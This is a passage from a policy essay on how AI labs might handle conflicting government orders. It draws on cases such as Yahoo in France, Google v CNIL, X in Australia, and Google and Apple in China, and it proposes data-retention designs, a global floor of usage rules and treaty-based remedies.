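### Obeying only where ordered

Yahoo did more than the Paris court had required, because the order covered only users in France. Yahoo had objected that it had no technical means of complying fully, so the court consulted three experts. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France from their internet addresses, which it already used to show them French advertisements. Two thought that asking users to state their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%. The court then confirmed its order, even though no filter would identify every user in France.

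The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position in 2019, in *Google v CNIL*. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and later offered to block them for anyone searching from the person's home country, whichever version they used. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000.

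The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that EU law required Google to remove the links only for searches within the EU. Google also had to prevent Europeans from reaching the links through non-EU versions of its search engine, or at least "seriously" discourage them. The judges noted that many countries do not recognize this right, and that the balance between privacy and access to information varies around the world. EU legislators had struck that balance only for Europe.

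Worldwide removal remains possible under the ruling. The court thought the EU could legislate for it, and that a national authority could still order it after weighing the rights involved.

In 2024 an Australian judge was more skeptical of worldwide orders. After a man stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered the social network X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. Meta and Reddit took down posts with the video altogether, according to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X blocked the posts only for Australian internet addresses, so Australians could still watch the video through a VPN.

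In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett agreed with the regulator that the law was meant to protect everyone physically in Australia. But the law required only "reasonable" steps, and he found X's argument that worldwide removal went beyond them "powerful". He reasoned that ordering worldwide removal would let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see, and would clash with the respect that countries owe each other's laws. He refused to extend a temporary order against X. The regulator later dropped the court case and left the dispute to a tribunal, as iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X* reports, so the court never gave a final ruling.

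Some courts have been less cautious. In 2017, in a dispute over copied technology, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

A lab can often locate chatbot users at least as well as Yahoo could, since it may have their phone number and payment card in addition to their internet address. It has more trouble locating people who use apps that business customers build on its model, because it sees only requests from the customers' servers. It would have to make those customers apply the local filter.

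A lab can comply with an order only in the country that issued it. This works for orders to block certain answers. It protects users much less when the lab has to disclose their conversations, because once officials have a copy, they can send it anywhere.

### Challenging the order

X argued its case before a court of the country that had issued the order. Instead of appealing in France, Yahoo asked a federal court in California, where it was based, to declare the French orders unenforceable. The trial judge agreed, on free-speech grounds. In 2006 six of the eleven appeal judges voted to dismiss the case, three because they thought it premature and three because they thought the court had no power over the French groups.

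The lead opinion did reassure Yahoo that an American court was "exceedingly unlikely" to make it pay a French penalty, because countries generally do not enforce each other's penalties. But that rule protects only assets outside the country that imposed the penalty, so a lab with an office and a bank account in Paris could still lose what it holds there.

A court challenge works best if the court is independent, the order exceeds a limit in the statute, and the judge can suspend the order before the harm is done. A lab disputing an order from its home state usually has to win in that state's courts. The result can be hard to predict, as when Anthropic's two lawsuits over its blacklisting by the Pentagon produced opposite rulings. Under China's National Intelligence Law, a company can only complain to another authority, so a lab there could not rely on a court challenge.

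### Leaving or adapting

Google and Apple both faced Chinese rules they disliked. Google moved its search service out of mainland China. Apple complied and moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to servers there.

According to the Internet Governance Project, Google launched a Chinese search site in January 2006 that left out results Chinese law prohibited and told users when it had done so. In January 2010, Google disclosed a cyberattack from China, said that outsiders had been reading human rights activists' email, and announced that it would stop censoring results. Google (2010) said in March that Chinese officials had made clear that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". It therefore redirected mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. An executive said the servers there were outside Chinese censorship law (Index on Censorship, *Google stops censoring Chinese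 searches with Hong Kong shift*, 2010).

Google only partly left China. It kept researchers and salespeople there, and stressed that its American executives had made every decision so that nobody would hold the Chinese staff responsible. It still needed a Chinese license. In June, after officials threatened to revoke the license, Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reports.

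Leaving let Google stop taking part in censorship, but mainland users gained little because the state could censor without it. Soon after the move, the legal news service Out-Law described reports that searches for sensitive terms led to blocked pages. In 2014 China blocked most of Google's services.

Apple complied in 2018 when new rules required cloud services in China to be run by Chinese companies. That's Mags' *Apple Turns Over China iCloud Services to State-Owned Data Firm* explains that the change applied only to accounts registered in China. On February 28 Apple moved those accounts from the United States to servers run by a state-owned company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data. MacRumors (2018) reports that the keys that unlock the accounts moved too, and quotes Apple as saying that it had argued against the rules but was "ultimately unsuccessful". It also reports that Guizhou-Cloud moved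 the data to the state-owned operator China Telecom a few months later.

Apple promised customers that it would not build a backdoor, according to Reisinger's *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data* (2018). But the Chinese authorities now had less need for one. BGR's *Apple Kowtows To China By Storing iCloud Data Locally* reports that they could get data through their own legal system instead of having to go through the American one.

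Apple's choice kept a useful service running for its Chinese customers and did not affect anyone else's account, but those customers lost the protection of having their data stored abroad. Google kept its rule but gave up most of the Chinese market. It could still offer search from outside mainland China, whereas Apple depended on China for manufacturing as well as sales.

An AI lab with few Chinese customers would lose little revenue by leaving China. But it could not easily serve mainland users from Hong Kong, as Google did, because a 2020 national security law lets Hong Kong police order companies to remove online content. Leaving also would not protect model weights already on a local company's machines. Sometimes a company can withdraw just one feature, as Apple did with its strongest encryption in Britain.

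### Arranging to be unable to comply

In 2016 an American grand jury demanded records about two phone numbers from the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One number had an account, and the company could supply only the dates it was created and last connected, because it stored almost nothing else. This approach worked because no law had required the company to keep more, and because it had chosen to store so little before the demand arrived. An AI lab could prepare in several similar ways.

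**Short retention** limits what a lab can disclose. If Larch, the hypothetical lab, deletes chats after 30 days and receives a warrant for the past 180 days of chats, it can hand over only the last 30 days. But police can still ask for live monitoring, and a court can suspend deletion, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. Quick deletion also makes misuse harder to investigate, which is why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days.

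**Confidential computing** helps protect data that a lab has to process. A chatbot has to read a message to answer it, so the encryption used by messaging apps is not enough. In confidential computing, the message stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the server's hardware that the operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the user's device can also check which software the server is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works on similar principles, and Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect.

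This design could also stop a silent change to one suspect's assistant, because the altered software would fail the check. It would not stop a government from ordering weaker software for everyone or pressing the lab to withdraw the service. The lab could still run classifiers inside the protected area, but its staff would find it much harder to spot one person misusing 50 accounts.

**A separate legal entity** can put data out of the parent company's reach, but it gives little protection if the parent's engineers can open its files, because American orders can cover data the parent controls. In Germany, from 2016, Microsoft let a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary control access to customers' data, and Microsoft could not get in without that company's permission. The service cost more and lacked newer features, and Microsoft stopped taking new customers for it in 2018. No American court decided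 whether the arrangement would have defeated a warrant.

Apple's arrangement in China shows that when a company uses an independent operator, the local state can give its orders to the operator instead. Staff are another weak point. India's 2021 internet rules require large social media companies to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution. If such a rule covered a lab, the police could arrest its employee even if the lab kept all its data abroad.

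**Keeping the weights out of a country** prevents its government from seizing the model or making a local host switch off the safeguards. The government can still obtain chats stored there or block the service. The lab must also turn away customers who want to run the model on local machines.

| Design | What it can defeat | What it does not defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Demands for old conversations | Live monitoring; orders to stop deleting |
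| Confidential computing | Most disclosure; secret changes for one user | Orders to redesign or withdraw the service |
| Independent local operator | Some orders served on the parent | Orders served on the operator |
| Weights kept abroad | Seizure; tampering by a local host | Blocking; orders from the home state |

None of these designs would defeat a home state's order to supply the ordinary product or to stop serving foreigners. British law can delay a change that would reduce a company's ability to help investigators, so a lab that wants confidential computing in Britain should build it before it receives a notice.

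### A global floor with local additions

A lab that expects conflicting orders could replace its promise of one identical policy with a global floor, a minimum set of rules that applies everywhere and to which the lab can add stricter local ones. The floor should be short, because the lab has to be willing to pay fines or lose a market rather than break any rule in it.

Rules belong in the floor if breaking them would harm people in other countries or cause irreversible damage. They should also protect people regardless of nationality. A ban on the mass surveillance of any population would meet that requirement, unlike Anthropic's limit on surveillance of Americans.

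| Rule | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No help with chemical or biological weapons | Floor | The harm crosses borders, and most states have already agreed by treaty not to assist |
| No sexual material involving children | Floor | The harm is severe, and few governments would demand an exception |
| No mass surveillance of any population | Floor | The harm is severe, but some governments will object |
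| No secretly turning an assistant against its user | Floor | Users everywhere rely on it, but British or Australian law may conflict |
| Nazi symbols, gambling, adult sexual content | Local addition | Countries disagree, and most of the effects are local |
| How long to keep conversations | Local setting | Laws contradict each other |
| "We never disclose conversations" | Neither | The lab cannot keep this promise |

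The lab could replace the last promise with a procedural one. It could promise to disclose conversations only under a binding order about specific people, read each order narrowly, challenge orders that go too far, and tell the user about the order when the law allows it.

**Who approves exceptions** matters as much as the wording. A country office has sales to protect, so it should only be able to propose local rules, and lawyers and safety researchers at headquarters should decide whether to adopt them. The same group could relax a rule above the floor for a hospital or police force, with written reasons and an expiry date. No customer should be exempt from the floor. If a committee of independent directors decides that a floor rule is wrong, the lab should change it for everybody and announce the change.

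If an order is secret, the people who normally decide how to respond may not be allowed to know about it, and the lawyer who opens the letter may have to decide almost alone. To avoid this, the lab should arrange security clearances in advance for a few senior people, including at least one from its safety team. Under a British notice, it would also have to ask the minister for permission to tell them.

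What the lab discloses depends on the kind of order. When local rules are public, it can tell users when it withholds something, as Google did early on in China. For secret orders, it can publish in advance which of its promises such orders could override, and in which countries. Where the law permits, it can also report how many orders it receives.

If a secret order makes a public statement untrue, the lab should at least delete the statement. In 2016 Reddit's transparency report dropped a line saying that the company had never received a secret national security order. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way. Readers could guess the reason but not confirm it. American courts have not settled whether a government can force a company to keep such a line.

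### Testing the floor on two orders

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for part of the capacity of Larch, which is based in California, and also demands that Larch drop its ban on mass surveillance. Larch can supply the capacity but reject the changed terms, since it does not regularly sell on them. Because the floor has no exceptions, Larch can show that it has never sold the model on any other terms.

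If the Commerce Department tells Larch to accept anyway, Larch can ask a court to suspend the order. It should decide beforehand whether to comply while it waits for a ruling. Having a floor strengthens Larch's case, but if the court refuses, Larch must violate either the floor or the law. If a foreign government made the same demand, Larch could close its office in that country, provided its model weights were still in the United States.

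The other order comes from India. Officials use Section 69 of the Information Technology Act to demand six months of a Delhi journalist's chats from Larch's Indian subsidiary, and tell it to keep the order confidential. Larch has deleted all but the last 30 days of chats, which are stored on American servers that the Indian staff cannot access. American law generally forbids Larch to give their contents to India, which has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Larch can supply basic account records and refer the officials to the slower treaty process for the chats.

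This response would keep Larch's written promises, which already include a warning to users in India that it may be unable to notify them. It would not protect the employees in Delhi, who could go to prison for failing to assist. Larch might have to close the subsidiary to keep them safe. If American prosecutors served a valid warrant for the same chats, Larch would comply, because doing so would not break any promise in the floor.

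### Remedies that need governments

A lab cannot settle a true conflict between two states on its own, but legislators could remove several of the conflicts, starting with military use. If Congress barred the armed forces from letting a model choose and strike a target by itself, a contract clause allowing any lawful use would no longer cover that use. The ban would apply whichever lab the Pentagon bought from, so no lab would lose a contract for refusing to allow it. It would also address the objection that unelected executives are setting military policy.

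Congress has done little of this so far. The defense act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A broader statute would still need inspectors who could check classified systems, and a later Congress could repeal it. A smaller fix would be to state in the Defense Production Act whether a rated order can require a supplier to remove a safeguard, which the current House bill does not specify.

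Agreements between countries on data orders would reduce conflicts over disclosure. If the United States reached a CLOUD Act agreement with the EU, like those it has with Britain and Australia, an American lab could lawfully answer a French court's order for a suspect's chats. But these agreements cover only criminal investigations, so they would not resolve conflicts over intelligence directives or orders to supply a model. An agreement with China is very unlikely.

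Governments could also add a clause that lets a company tell its home government about any foreign order affecting users outside the issuing country. Such a clause might have let Apple discuss its British notice fully with Congress, and it would make worldwide orders harder to hide from the other governments concerned.

**Common minimum safeguards** would do most to protect the floor. The AI Red Lines campaign, supported by researchers including Yoshua Bengio, calls for international limits on AI. If states agreed that no model may help make a biological weapon, a government that ordered a lab to break the rule would break its own commitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way, since it forbids its 193 member states to help anyone make chemical weapons. States are much less likely to agree to limit surveillance, because many of them want to do it.

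The American government opposes a global approach. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) refers to "the rejection of global governance".

The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 commits its signatories to safety standards set or recognized by "competent national authorities", but does not specify what a company should do if two authorities disagree or issue conflicting orders. The signatories also promise common methods of testing models and better warnings about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

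One passage in the Paris Call declaration acknowledges the danger of people tampering with models, particularly open ones, to remove safeguards, but it does not mention governments ordering their removal. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

The White House Accord of September 29 is about companies' internal controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. None of these covers what a company should do when a government order contradicts its policy. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's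 message as "police yourselves".

The board committee could be a sensible place to decide on changes to a global floor. But signing both texts gave Anthropic and OpenAI no legal defense against a British notice or an American rated order.
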